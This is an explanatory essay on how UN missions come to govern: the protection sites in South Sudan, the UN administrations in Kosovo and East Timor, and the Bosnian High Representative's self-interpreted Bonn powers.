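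Once the sites had a boundary, UNMISS had to decide what could cross it. Many of the new arrivals had recently been fighters. They counted as civilians if they gave up their weapons and uniforms, so UN police checked everyone at the gates. The checks missed some weapons, people smuggled in others through gaps in the perimeter, and the government accused UNMISS of harbouring its enemies, so UNMISS also searched inside the sites. In December 2014 it publicly destroyed 25 firearms, hundreds of knives and machetes and more than 1,500 rounds of ammunition.

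The sites were also extremely crowded, and residents suffered theft, gang violence, rape and murder. In most displacement camps the local police deal with crime, but many of these residents had fled from the government's own forces. UNMISS had brought in police officers to train the South Sudanese police. These officers now had to police what were in effect towns, with little guidance and often without the right experience. They patrolled daily and organised unpaid residents into "community watch groups".

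Arrests created a harder problem, which Stern (2015) describes in *Establishing Safety and Security at Protection of Civilians Sites*. Under the mission's agreement with the government, South Sudanese law applied on the bases, but the UN had exclusive control of them. UNMISS had no executive authority, so it could not try anyone. UN procedure allowed its police to hold a suspect for up to 72 hours while a committee considered whether a transfer to the government would be safe. It rarely was, since the suspect might face abuse or execution. In October 2014 UNMISS proposed an agreement to protect the suspects it transferred. South Sudan's Council of Ministers rejected it, and some mission staff believed the death penalty was the obstacle.

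UNMISS could not safely release a suspected murderer back into the site, and if it expelled him, he might slip back in or be killed outside. It therefore held some people indefinitely. Stern argues that the authority to protect civilians by "all necessary means" covers holding someone who threatens other residents, but that indefinite detention without trial violates international human rights law. At first UNMISS used makeshift cells such as shipping containers. Then it set up a fenced area with air-conditioned trailers, but detainees could walk out because the UN would not use force to keep them in. Finally it built proper holding facilities and brought in corrections officers. These changes made detention more humane and secure, but also more like a prison.

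UNMISS set up panels of residents to mediate minor disputes, but they could not impose a decision. Chiefs also held customary courts, which dealt with most civil cases. Many of these concerned adultery, elopement or pregnancy outside marriage, and the usual remedy was compensation in cattle or cash. Outside the sites, the man might be detained until his family had collected the payment. Inside, the UN released him because it did not regard adultery as a crime, though one resident told Stern's colleagues that the man had broken "the greatest law" of the culture. The woman's relatives sometimes took revenge, so chiefs asked UN police to hold such men for their own safety, but the UN refused.

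Some residents in these cases wanted UNMISS to govern more than it was willing to. When UNMISS refused, it was still deciding whose law applied, although it had good reasons to refuse. Customary punishments could include whipping, and families treated women in these disputes as property.

UNMISS also left gaps that other people filled. Some watch-group members beat suspects, and in one case young boys spent several days in a container in the sun. At one Juba site, the watch group collected "taxes" from traders and from residents who worked for aid organisations. The camp chairman said the money supported the group and its members' families, but many residents called the collection an abuse of power. *The future of protection of civilian sites*, a later research memo, is more favourable to the sites' local authorities and describes a significant role for them as go-betweens with the UN. Both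 assessments are plausible. Two hundred thousand people would need some kind of authority in any case, and UNMISS could choose only how much of it to exercise itself.

### A narrower mandate and a larger job

On 27 May 2014, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2155 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2155 (2014), Extends Mandate of Mission*, 2014). It cut the mandate to four areas: protecting civilians, investigating human rights abuses, helping aid get through and supporting the ceasefire. The Council recognised that "certain Mission tasks will therefore be ceased", chiefly building up the state. According to Stern, it did so because of reports that the government, like the opposition, was deliberately attacking civilians.

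The written mandate thus became narrower overall, but the Council also added the task of maintaining "public safety and security" within the protection sites. It set ceilings of 12,500 troops and 1,323 police. UN police had been maintaining order in the sites since December, so the Council formalized an expansion that had already happened. It did not say what UNMISS should do with the people its police arrested, and it did not grant the courts or legal powers that normally go with keeping public order. UNMISS largely stopped helping South Sudan's police and did their work itself for about 100,000 people. A count of mandated tasks, such as the 209 that the UN secretary-general later complained of, would not capture that change.

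South Sudan's ambassador, Francis Deng, asked the Council to restore state-building in future mandates and warned that the world might otherwise have to deal with the consequences of a state that did not function. He was not neutral, since his government stood to lose help, but he had a point. The sites could not safely close until people could trust the police and courts outside them. But it would have been hard to justify training the security forces of a government whose soldiers had been killing civilians a few months earlier.

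UNMISS ended up governing the sites despite its reluctance, which probably made it govern them worse. A former staff member told Arensen that the leadership rejected long-term planning because it would have meant accepting the sites as long-term. UNMISS also did not ask for extra money for them. In December 2015, two years after the first people arrived, the site at Bentiu still had no complete fence. Armed men had entered through a gap that May and searched for particular residents, and the mission's reaction force took 40 minutes to assemble.

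### Handing the sites over

In 2015 the government blocked early attempts to move people out of the sites at Bor and Wau. About 20,000 people left the sites voluntarily in the year after the warring parties signed a new peace agreement in September 2018, according to the head of UNMISS, David Shearer, quoted in the Sudan Tribune's *Nearly 200,000 civilians still seeking safety in PoCs* (2019). The six sites still held 190,455 people in November 2019, according to the International Peace Institute's *Prioritization and Sequencing of Peacekeeping Mandates* (2020), which also reports that the mission's protection work mostly centred on the sites. UNMISS had gained authority there but was less present for people facing local violence elsewhere.

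In September 2020 UNMISS began to withdraw its guards and turn the sites into ordinary displacement camps under the government's protection. It justified the change in Juba by citing the ceasefire, the new unity government and a large fall in political violence, and said that residents already moved freely between the camps and the town. By February 2023 UNMISS ran only the Malakal site.

The handover allowed UNMISS to use its troops differently. *In South Sudan, Protection of Civilians sites are transitioning into Internally Displaced Persons Camps*, by Salifu, quotes Shearer's successor, Nicholas Haysom, on sending them to trouble spots and setting up temporary bases. UNMISS then had trouble closing some of these bases because people nearby did not want to lose them, according to participants at a workshop described in the International Peace Institute's *Prioritization and Sequencing of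 Security Council Mandates* (2023). The handover did not empty the camps, and Bentiu still had the country's largest in 2023. These accounts come largely from the UN and people who work with it, so they are better evidence of where the troops went than of how safe the residents were afterwards.

Even so, the handover shows that a mission can give up powers it has acquired in this way, although in this case it took nearly seven years and a peace agreement.

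### The expectation of protection

People ran to the bases because they expected the soldiers there to help. Jaïr van der Lijn of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traces the official version of this idea to the 1999 inquiry into the UN's failure in Rwanda, which wrote of "the perception and the expectation of protection" created by an operation's presence. The Brahimi Report, a 2000 review of UN peace operations, took up the argument and concluded that peacekeepers who witness violence against civilians should be "presumed to be authorized to stop it".

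People who see peacekeepers nearby may stay when they would otherwise have fled. If they do, the mission has affected their chances of survival and owes them something, whatever its mandate. SIPRI's analysis supports the claim about behaviour, noting that civilians who wrongly expect protection can end up in greater danger. This happened to some of those who sheltered with UNMISS. Armed Nuer overran its base at Akobo in December 2013 and killed at least 20 people who had taken refuge there. In February 2016 attackers entered the Malakal site through holes that residents had already reported. The peacekeepers withdrew for 16 hours, and at least 19 residents died, or 25 by another count.

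The Brahimi Report also raised a serious objection to its own principle. Hundreds of thousands of civilians lived in areas with UN missions, and the troops could have protected only a small fraction of them. If presence alone creates a duty to protect, every mission has a duty it cannot fulfil. Trying to do more can make the problem worse. After critics attacked UNMISS for its passivity during violence in Jonglei state in 2011 and 2012, the mission announced an ambitious protection strategy, which raised expectations further. It then had to start an outreach programme to explain its limits.

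Van der Lijn's remedy is a public mandate that specifies which places, groups or activities a mission will cover. That would be fairer to people who have time to plan. It would probably have made little difference at Tongping, where people fleeing gunmen were not going to check the mandate's terms first.

### Whose demand counts

A group's connections, as well as its need, affect how much protection it gets from a mission. *Particularized Protection* (Shesterinina and Job, 2016) distinguishes between groups whose safety the Council only calls for, often women and children, and groups it specifically authorises a mission to protect. The groups in the second category tend to be UN staff, ministers, foreign nationals, aid workers and journalists, who matter to the UN itself, the host state, other governments, aid organisations or the media. Missions report their difficulties to New York, the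 Council adds such groups when it revises the mandate, and commanders with too few troops guard them first. Most local civilians, whose suffering was the original reason for the mission, get little effective protection.

From 2004, the UN mission in Côte d'Ivoire was authorised to protect civilians in general, but it also had specific instructions about government ministers. After a French base was bombed that November, the mission gave priority to foreigners and international staff, and the Security Council later added foreign nationals to the mandate. In Somalia, the Council in 2007 authorised African Union troops to protect their own personnel and the transitional government, but not civilians at large. When pirates threatened ships carrying food aid, the European Union and others soon protected them.

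Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and limited resources may explain part of the pattern, since a platoon can guard a minister's hotel but guarding every village would take an army. Shesterinina and Job accept that resources matter but deny that they explain everything. South Sudan only partly fits their argument. In resolution 2155 the Council mentioned foreign nationals, aid workers and oil installations, alongside displaced people, schools and hospitals. Yet most of the people UNMISS sheltered had no powerful friends abroad and had simply managed to reach a base. In August 2015 the protection sites held about one in eight of the people displaced inside the country, and even the aid agencies could not reach many of the others. Distance from a UN base seems to have mattered at least as much as influence.

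A mission can also turn people away. In January 2016 several thousand people fled to the UNMISS base at Yambio, according to an aid manager whom Arensen interviewed. UNMISS refused to let them in, sent them to an aid organisation's compound nearby and guarded its perimeter. They went home after a couple of nights. So UNMISS could protect people without taking them in, at least when there was somewhere else to put them and the danger passed quickly, neither of which was true in Juba in 2013.

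### Request, consent and dependence

In eastern Congo many people have demanded that the UN leave. In November 2012 the rebel group M23 took the city of Goma while UN troops, who seemed to outnumber the rebels and were much better equipped, stood by. Crowds across the region threw stones at UN staff and burned down compounds. In July 2022 protesters demanding that the mission leave stormed UN bases in Goma and other towns. More than thirty people died, including peacekeepers.

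The protesters in Goma complained mainly that the mission had failed to protect them. Some may have wanted a stronger mission, but those who told it to leave should be taken at their word, since people can reasonably conclude after two decades that a guardian is not going to do its job. The Council approved a phased withdrawal only in December 2023, after Congo's government had pressed for one. The protesters needed their government to get the mission reduced, although civilians in Juba had enlarged one in a day without anybody's permission.

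Demand for protection is therefore poor evidence that people accept everything that comes with it. The crowd at Tongping asked for shelter from gunmen. To consent to the authority that followed, people would have had to understand it, be able to refuse it and be able to change their minds later. UNMISS agreed ground rules with community leaders, but residents often chose those leaders by clan or home area, which left women poorly represented, and some leaders used their positions to enrich themselves. Residents could also hardly refuse. Apon, an elderly man in Malakal, told Arensen, "if we leave we will be killed".

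The weapons searches were still justified, since residents had a strong claim to safety from one another. But the justification was the danger rather than the residents' agreement, so it would weaken as the danger passed.

Dependence usually comes later, once people have arranged their lives around a mission. Devex's *What will happen when South Sudan's UN camps close* describes a man who had recovered from tuberculosis at a clinic in the Malakal site and worried about how friends still in treatment would manage outside. Some leaders at Tongping depended on the site for their power, which complicated its closure. UNMISS staff often argued that good services attracted people in the first place. Donors spent $18 million on the Bentiu site, and its population rose from about 50,000 to over 120,000 during 2015. Arensen thinks it more likely that people came because nobody was protecting them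 elsewhere, and the timing supports this, since the rise came during months of intense fighting in the surrounding state. It is harder to say why so many stayed after the 2018 peace agreement, because the population figures would look the same whether people stayed out of fear, because they had lost their homes, or because clinics were lacking elsewhere.

One practical sign of consent is that people can refuse part of an arrangement and keep the rest. In late 2014 the World Food Programme wanted to replace food handouts at a Juba site with vouchers for residents to spend with traders. A rumour spread that traders from the Dinka, President Kiir's ethnic group, would poison the food, and residents chose a new chairman who promised to stop the scheme. For four months nobody distributed any food. The residents then received an ultimatum that let them pick the traders. They chose local Nuer traders,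 and the voucher scheme went ahead.

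## Why does keeping order lead to running courts, police and budgets?

In South Sudan, UN police could arrest a murder suspect but had no court to try him in. In Kosovo and East Timor in 1999, the Security Council put the UN in charge of the courts, police, schools and budget from the outset. Protective military forces arrived first, and UN governments followed within days in Kosovo and within weeks in East Timor.

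Both missions had broad mandates from the start, so neither is an example of mission creep, and counting them as such would overstate how common gradual expansion is. They do show why mission designers sometimes abandon a narrow mandate.

### Two governments by resolution

In early 1999 Serbian and Yugoslav forces were killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks, until it agreed to withdraw those forces. On 10 June the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1244, published as *S/RES/1244 (1999)*, which set up two bodies. The Kosovo Force (KFOR), a NATO-led army, was to deter new fighting, demilitarise the Albanian guerrillas and keep public order until civilians could take over. The UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) was to perform "basic civilian administrative functions where and as long as required", maintain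 law and order, organise elections and support reconstruction.

East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted on 30 August 1999 by 78.5 per cent to reject autonomy within Indonesia and move towards independence. Militias that wanted to stay with Indonesia, sometimes helped by its security forces, then burned towns and killed people across the territory. In resolution 1264, of 15 September, the UN Security Council authorised an Australian-led force, INTERFET, to restore security, protect the UN mission that had run the vote and help aid get through. INTERFET largely kept to this narrow protective mandate until it handed over to UN peacekeepers in February 2000.

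It could do so because somebody else had the rest of the work. On 25 October, forty days after authorising INTERFET, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1272, which created the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET) and gave it all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice. It also approved up to 8,950 troops and 1,640 police, as Rutsch reports in *East Timor*. The Council had not changed its mind in those forty days. Indonesia and Portugal, the former colonial power, had agreed in May that the UN would take over if voters rejected autonomy, and in resolution 1264 the Council had already asked the Secretary-General to plan for it. (It made a comparable choice in November 2025, when it endorsed the Board of Peace as a transitional administration for Gaza.)

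In Kosovo, UN officials read their mandate broadly. Resolution 1244 does not contain the word "legislative", but Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Security Council in a United Nations report of 12 July 1999 that the UN mission, UNMIK, would hold all legislative and executive powers. On 25 July Bernard Kouchner, the head of the mission, signed UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999) and made it effective from 10 June. Under it he exercised "all legislative and executive authority with respect to Kosovo", could appoint or remove any official or judge, and administered all Yugoslav and Serbian state property there. This reading of the mandate was reasonable, since nobody can run a province without making rules, and the Council let it stand.

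UNTAET's first regulation, of 27 November, used almost the same sentence for UNTAET's head, Sérgio Vieira de Mello. He had run UNMIK for its first month.

### What had collapsed

The best account of these early months is *Collapse and Reconstruction of a Judicial System* (2001), by the German judge Hansjörg Strohmeyer. He was a legal adviser to both missions, so he knew the pressures on them well but was hardly neutral about how they responded.

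Strohmeyer points out that the interventions themselves had left the two territories without a government. To protect Kosovo's Albanians, NATO had made the Serbian police and army leave, and most of the judges and administrators left too. The few officials who stayed soon received death threats. Politically motivated appointments had filled the courts with Serbs, and only 30 of Kosovo's 756 judges and prosecutors were Albanian.

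According to the United Nations report, neither of Kosovo's power stations was running, nobody had collected rubbish since March, the schools were shut, and the municipalities had received no government money for months. More than 650,000 refugees came home within four weeks, many of them to burned houses. Some of the refugees took revenge on Serbs or seized their flats, and criminal gangs moved in.

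The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), the main Albanian guerrilla force, meanwhile installed its own administrators, and Albanian groups tried to take over town halls, hospitals and radio stations. On 20 June Vieira de Mello announced that control of a public institution could not change without UNMIK's approval. If the UN had refused to govern, armed men would have chosen Kosovo's rulers.

East Timor was worse off. The militias had wrecked between 60 and 80 per cent of all buildings, including most of the courts, and had burned the law books and case files. Indonesia had never appointed an East Timorese judge or prosecutor, and the outsiders it had appointed had fled. Strohmeyer estimates that fewer than ten lawyers remained. To find more, INTERFET dropped leaflets from aircraft asking anyone with legal training to report to the nearest office. A week later, seventeen people had come forward.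 They sat on the ground at their first meetings because the militias and departing soldiers had left no chairs.

### From an arrest to a budget

KFOR's soldiers had a mandate to keep order, so they arrested people for arson, assault and murder. Within two weeks they were holding more than two hundred people in army tents. Human rights law requires the authorities to bring a detainee promptly before a judge, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1988 that four days and six hours was too long. UNMIK aimed to do it within 72 hours, so it needed judges almost at once.

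The UN mission in Kosovo appointed nine judges and prosecutors on 30 June 1999, three of them Serbs, and sent them around the province as mobile units. By mid-July they had held hearings for 249 detainees and released 112. The detainees needed defence lawyers, and most would accept only one from their own ethnic group.

The missions also needed prisons for people the judges did not release. The retreating Yugoslav forces had taken Kosovo's prisoners with them to Serbia, and the guards had fled. In East Timor the militias had burned every prison, and donors were reluctant to pay for new ones. For lack of cells, UN police there had to limit arrests, and sometimes released people suspected of serious crimes to make room for returning militiamen suspected of atrocities.

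Courts also need a budget, because judges have to be paid. When two delegates from an American human rights organisation visited Kosovo that autumn, UNMIK had appointed 57 judges and prosecutors but, four months into its mission, had not paid them. Human Rights First's *A Fragile Peace* (1999) called the lack of resources "scandalous". The delegates also heard that people linked to the KLA were pressing judges to free suspects, and they found an unusually high rate of releases. Late pay may have made the judges easier to influence.

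UNMIK's payroll extended beyond the courts. At the end of September it began a second round of stipends for 50,000 teachers, firefighters, utility workers and other public employees. Foreign donors covered the total of 7.68 million German marks, about 154 marks each. Donors might stop paying, and Annan had said in July that UNMIK would raise money through local taxes and excise duties. On 3 September the UNMIK customs service, which employed 40 experienced officers from Kosovo, started to collect duties at the border with Macedonia. UNMIK issued rules on public order, customs and currency within six weeks of its first regulation, according to the dated list in *Regulations 1999*.

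In November 1999, less than five months after KFOR had put its first detainees in tents, UNMIK issued a budget of 125 million marks. According to UNMIK, donors provided nearly 70 per cent of it, and the rest was to come from customs, excise and sales taxes. The spending schedule in UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/17* (1999) included 126 employees for a tax administration.

Some steps in this sequence were more avoidable than others. An arrest requires a judge, and a judge needs law to decide a case. Somebody must pay the judge, but foreign governments, instead of local taxpayers, could have funded the courts for years at little cost to themselves. UNMIK introduced taxes largely because it was also paying teachers and firefighters, and because it meant to leave behind a government that could support itself. The need for order explains the courts, police and prisons, but the rest of the UN's government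 had other purposes.

Without governing, INTERFET could hold suspects for a few months, but it had no authority to try them. An INTERFET legal adviser gave each detainee a first hearing within 24 hours. If the adviser did not order a release, four other military lawyers reviewed the case within 96 hours, one acting for the prosecution and one for the defence, and reported daily to the commander. The Red Cross and relatives could visit. The system was orderly and humane, and Strohmeyer recommends a similar one for the start of future missions. In January 2000, INTERFET transferred more than 25 detainees to the UN police and the first East Timorese judges. Without a UN government to receive them, it would have faced the same dilemma over its detainees as UNMISS later did in South Sudan.

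### Whose law?

Any court needs to know which law it is applying. In Kosovo, UNMIK took almost six months to settle which law applied.

In its first regulation, UNMIK kept the laws that had applied before 24 March 1999, the day the NATO bombing began, except where they conflicted with human rights standards, the mission's mandate or its regulations. UNMIK took these laws to be Yugoslav and Serbian law. Strohmeyer writes that it did so for purely practical reasons, because it wanted to avoid a legal vacuum and local lawyers had trained in that system.

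Many Albanian judges refused to apply the Serbian criminal code, which the Serbian authorities had used against Albanians for a decade. They wanted to apply Kosovo's own code, which Serbia's parliament had revoked in 1989 when it ended the province's autonomy. They argued that the revocation had breached the Yugoslav constitution, and that Kosovo's code was therefore still valid in March 1999 and covered by UNMIK's wording. They had fewer objections to the federal Yugoslav codes, because representatives of Kosovo had helped pass them in the 1970s. Some reliance on federal law was also hard to avoid, since Kosovo's code had no provisions on war crimes.

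UNMIK did not settle which legal code applied for months, and judges used whichever one they preferred. Human Rights First warned that soldiers or police might have arrested suspects under one set of rules and judges might have heard their cases under another, which would give the suspects grounds for appeal. Some judges resigned in protest. Albanian political leaders threatened to stop cooperating with the UN, and training for judges stalled because nobody knew what to teach them.

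UNMIK gave way on 12 December and issued Regulation 1999/24, which required the courts to apply UNMIK's regulations and the law in force on 22 March 1989, just before the constitutional changes that ended Kosovo's autonomy. UNMIK backdated this rule to 10 June as well, with a special provision for what the courts had done in the meantime. The regulation also abolished the death penalty and allowed courts to ask the head of the mission to clarify it.

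Strohmeyer thinks the Albanians' demand was mainly political, because the older laws were no more democratic than the Serbian laws that had replaced them. He is probably right about the content of the laws, but the judges were objecting to where the laws came from. Applying Serbian law would imply that Kosovo was still in some sense under Serbian rule, while applying the law of 1989 would imply that Serbia's abolition of Kosovo's autonomy did not count. The Council had reaffirmed Yugoslavia's territorial integrity in resolution 1244 and left Kosovo's final status for later. UNMIK was supposed to be neutral on that question, but it had to choose which law to apply even in an ordinary burglary trial, and either choice would seem to take a side.

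In East Timor the UN kept Indonesian law on similar terms, with less dispute. Its lawyers referred to the laws "applied" there before the UN arrived, rather than the "applicable" laws, to avoid retroactively endorsing the occupation. Inexperienced judges still had to compare each provision with international human rights standards and work out a replacement if it failed. They could easily see that twenty days' detention without a hearing was unacceptable, but found it much harder to decide what the limit should be.

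### Who could overrule the administrators?

Kouchner and Vieira de Mello could each make a law, carry it out and dismiss the judge who had to apply it. Annan's July report also made the head of UNMIK "the final authority" on interpreting his own powers, much like the High Representative who oversees Bosnia's peace agreement. The people he governed could not vote him out. At first they could not easily read his laws either, because UNMIK had no official gazette and in the autumn of 1999 was still publishing its regulations through press releases and leaflets.

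Jarat Chopra, who ran UNTAET's district administration until he resigned in early 2000, attacked this arrangement in *The UN's Kingdom of East Timor* (2000). He compared the UN's position there to a pre-constitutional king's, and argued that its officials were so attached to their authority that they kept the East Timorese out of government. One of his examples was a World Bank plan to give development money to elected village councils. UNTAET at first resisted the plan but later accepted it.

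UNMIK set up an ombudsperson for Kosovo in 2000 and appointed the Polish lawyer Marek Antoni Nowicki, who became one of its harshest critics. In special reports in 2001 he objected to the broad legal immunity of UNMIK and KFOR personnel and to detention by executive order. That year Kouchner's successor, Hans Haekkerup, had continued to detain men suspected of bombing a bus full of Serbs after a panel of international judges ordered their release. In his 2002 annual report Nowicki concluded that UNMIK was neither democratic in structure nor bound by the rule of law in practice. He could only recommend changes. In 2006 UNMIK removed itself from the ombudsperson's jurisdiction and created a human rights panel whose opinions were advisory.

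The UN's defenders reply that no local authority could yet take over. This was largely true of Kosovo in 1999. The KLA and its main Albanian rival, the Democratic League, both claimed to lead the province, but neither had won an election that all of Kosovo's communities recognised, and tens of thousands of Serbs were fleeing. That argument is weaker for East Timor, where nearly four-fifths of voters had just backed independence and the resistance movement had a widely accepted leader, Xanana Gusmão. The East Timorese had hardly any trained officials, but they had people who could have taken political decisions and given orders to foreign experts.

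Both missions consulted local people. Vieira de Mello appointed a council of 15, eleven of them East Timorese, and enlarged it to 33 members in October 2000. East Timorese held three of the five seats on the commission that chose East Timor's judges, so they could outvote the foreigners. In January 2000 UNMIK agreed to share administration with Kosovo's political parties, though UNMIK's head kept legislative and executive authority.

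But although the lack of a local government is a reason for the UN to hold power, it doesn't justify leaving that power unchecked. The Council could have set up an independent court, staffed by foreign judges if necessary, that could overrule the administrators. Such a court might have been slow, and in an emergency it might have released dangerous men, but it could have reviewed detentions like those Haekkerup ordered.

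In *United Nations Justice*, Trenkov-Wermuth (2010) argues that the UN had no precedent or doctrine for running courts and "confused ends with means", so its approach detracted from a sustainable legal system in both places. Strohmeyer's own account partly supports this criticism. None of the first East Timorese judges had served as a judge or prosecutor before, and UNTAET could not give them enough training or mentors. But he also explains that the UN appointed them so fast because it could not find enough foreign judges who knew the legal tradition, and because people who had just won their freedom expected to see their own lawyers on the bench.

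### Two exits

UNTAET's first mandate ran only until 31 January 2001. The Council extended it while the East Timorese elected an assembly and wrote a constitution. East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002, but a smaller UN mission stayed on, and its police kept executive authority until 2004.

The new state nearly broke apart four years after independence. In March 2006 the government dismissed almost 600 soldiers, over a third of the army, who had gone on strike over alleged discrimination against men from the west of the country. By May soldiers and police were shooting at each other in the capital, Dili. Several dozen people died and about 150,000 fled their homes. The government asked for foreign troops, and Australia again led the force. In August the Council created a new mission, UNMIT, with up to 1,608 police officers. They took over policing and handed it back district by district,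 finishing in March 2011. UNMIT left at the end of 2012.

Some observers concluded that the UN had left too early. Others thought it had built the police force badly, a problem that staying longer might not have fixed. Both explanations fit the facts, and so does a third, that East Timorese politicians quarrelled over matters no foreign administration could have settled for them. The UN returned at the request of an elected government. It took over policing but did not govern the country again, and the East Timorese kept their parliament, courts and budget.

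The Security Council set up UNMIK, the UN mission in Kosovo, for an "initial period of 12 months". It is still there 27 years later, though with much less authority. UNMIK began handing many of its powers to elected local institutions in 2001. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, and a European Union mission took over much of the remaining work on police and justice later that year. The UN's April 2026 report on UNMIK describes a territory with its own elections, government, police and constitutional court. UNMIK's stated priorities are now to promote security, stability and respect for human rights.

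Resolution 1244 helps to explain this, because it continues UNMIK after its first year "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Closing the mission therefore takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. UNTAET had an end date, so it would have closed if the Council had failed to agree on an extension. The politics also differed. Indonesia had accepted East Timor's departure and no permanent member objected to its independence, whereas Serbia still claims Kosovo, with support from Russia and China. With a fixed end date, UNMIK might have closed long ago, or Kosovo's status might have become a crisis at every renewal.

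In late 2026 Security Council members were still arguing over whether to close UNMIK. In April the American representative called it an "overfunded peacekeeping mission without peacekeepers" and said its time was over, according to the United Nations' *Kosovo mission head warns ‘mistrust’ threatens post-election stability* (2026). At the Council's meeting on 20 October the United States again asked for its closure, and Russia and China objected, as Sufaj (2026) reported in *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën*. Russia wanted to strengthen the mission, according to *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu* (2026).

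## What happens when a guardian interprets its own mandate?

The head of the UN mission in Kosovo had final authority to interpret his mandate, but a Security Council resolution had also put his mission in charge of the province. Bosnia's High Representative began with the same authority to interpret his mandate and few other powers. Two years later he was imposing laws, and in 1999 he dismissed an elected president, all without any change to the treaty that defined his job.

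### A coordinator with the last word

The war in Bosnia and Herzegovina killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995. The Dayton peace agreement of December 1995 kept Bosnia as one state but divided it into two largely self-governing "entities": Republika Srpska, which is mostly Serb, and a Federation of mostly Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats. A NATO-led force, IFOR, separated the opposing armies. A civilian, the High Representative, was to look after everything else in the settlement, including refugees, reconstruction and human rights. The High Representative's mandate was limited, though not strictly protective, since the soldiers did the protecting.

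The Office of the High Representative (OHR) publishes its founding text, *Annex 10*, which is only a few pages long. The High Representative was to monitor the settlement, stay in close contact with the parties, coordinate the civilian agencies while respecting their autonomy, and "facilitate" the resolution of difficulties. He had no authority over the soldiers, and the annex does not mention making laws or dismissing anyone.

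Article V of the annex made the High Representative "the final authority in theater regarding interpretation of this Agreement". The clause was useful because the parties that signed the annex had just fought a war, and each could otherwise have stalled the work by disputing what the annex meant. But the annex also defines the High Representative's own job, so the clause gave him the final say on what that job was.

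### Bonn, December 1997

The Peace Implementation Council (PIC), a group of about 55 states and organisations, oversees the settlement. A smaller Steering Board gives the High Representative political guidance. The annex mentions neither body.

By the time the PIC met in Bonn on 9 and 10 December 1997, its members had lost patience with Bosnia's leaders. OHR's *PIC Bonn Conclusions* list their failures to pass a citizenship law, agree on a flag, and give the constitutional court a budget. Both entities still had property laws that kept hundreds of thousands of people out of their pre-war homes. By then almost any public business could count as implementing the peace, and the PIC also wanted trains between the entities, compulsory car insurance, and a joint team at the coming Winter Olympics in Nagano.

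Near the end of the document, the PIC "welcomes the High Representative's intention" to use his authority over interpretation to resolve difficulties "by making binding decisions, as he judges necessary". He could set the time, place and chairmanship of official meetings. When the parties failed to agree, he could impose interim measures that would last until Bosnia's own institutions adopted something consistent with the peace agreement. He could also take "other measures" to ensure that the parties carried out the agreement, such as action against officials he found to be in breach of it.

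The legal argument joins two parts of Annex 10. One gave the High Representative the task of facilitating the resolution of difficulties, and the other, Article V, gave him the final say on what the annex meant. He could therefore decide that facilitating included making decisions himself. This is the weak step, because helping people to agree is quite different from deciding for them, but Article V also entitled him to rule on that objection.

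It is also unclear who expanded the mandate. Carlos Westendorp, the Spanish diplomat who then held the post, announced what he intended to do, and the PIC welcomed it. In OHR's *Statement to the Media* (1997), issued the day after the conference, his staff said his "existing mandate" had been "strengthened to enable binding arbitration". Arbitrators normally get their power from the parties to a dispute, but Bosnia's parties had not signed anything new.

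Westendorp later admitted, "It was not very legal". *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (BiH Dayton Project, 2022) quotes him and reports a similar verdict from Matthew Parish, a lawyer who had worked for the international administration in Bosnia. The project's website is partisan and hosts Republika Srpska's reports to the UN, but Westendorp had no obvious reason to speak against himself.

OHR's *It is not up to local politicians to define the mandate* calls the High Representative's authority "a legal fact" that rests on the Dayton text and on later Chapter VII resolutions. The resolutions are the stronger part of this argument. From 1998 the Security Council repeatedly affirmed that the High Representative could make binding decisions on the matters listed at Bonn, and it could have granted that power from the start. But he was already using the power, based on a reading of the Dayton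 text, when the Council endorsed it.

When journalists in Bonn asked whether Bosnia had become an international protectorate, Klaus Kinkel, the German foreign minister, said no. Westendorp answered "not yet", according to The Independent.

### Nine hundred decisions

The Peace Implementation Council had given Bosnia's parliament until 15 December 1997 to pass the citizenship law. Carlos Westendorp, the High Representative, imposed it on 16 December, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*. In February 1998 he also chose a flag for the country.

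High Representatives issued about 30 binding decisions in 1998, around 90 in each of the next two years, and about 150 each in 2002 and 2004. The total has since passed 900. The decisions covered state symbols, courts, property, the economy, broadcasting and the government of the divided city of Mostar, and they removed well over a hundred officials. The count is only a rough measure of power, because some decisions corrected earlier ones or lifted old bans. It also excludes laws that Bosnian parliaments passed because they expected the High Representative to impose something similar if they refused.

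One of the most popular decisions concerned car number plates. After the war, a plate showed which side a driver came from, and driving into the other entity could be dangerous. In 1998 Westendorp introduced a common plate that used only letters found in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. This inexpensive change gave people back the freedom to travel, and traffic between the entities grew quickly.

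In March 1999 Westendorp removed Nikola Poplašen, the elected president of Republika Srpska. Poplašen had refused to nominate a prime minister acceptable to the assembly's majority and had tried to dismiss the sitting prime minister, Milorad Dodik, who had Western support. Removing a president went far beyond disciplining officials who skipped meetings, though it fitted the phrase "other measures".

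The largest purge came on 30 June 2004. Paddy Ashdown, the British politician who was then High Representative, removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials, including the speaker of Republika Srpska's assembly, Dragan Kalinić. Ashdown held them responsible for a system that protected suspected war criminals. They had no hearing beforehand and could not appeal.

A High Representative also read the interpretation clause broadly. The clause, in Article V, covers "this Agreement", which most naturally means Annex 10, but Bosnia's constitution is Annex 4. In OHR's *Decision on the interpretation of Article V.5a of Annex 4*, he relied on the clause to interpret the constitution's provision on civilian command of the armed forces, although Bosnia had a constitutional court for such questions. The decision describes him as the final authority on the "civilian implementation aspects of the peace agreement",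 which is broader than the wording of the annex.

### Were the powers justified?

The case for the powers starts with obstruction by the nationalist parties that had fought the war. These parties won most of the early elections, and they had good reasons to obstruct the settlement. Their supporters were living in other people's houses, and hard borders between communities kept voters frightened and smuggling profitable. Bosnia's constitution also gave each of the three main peoples ways to veto legislation, so one party could stop almost anything at state level.

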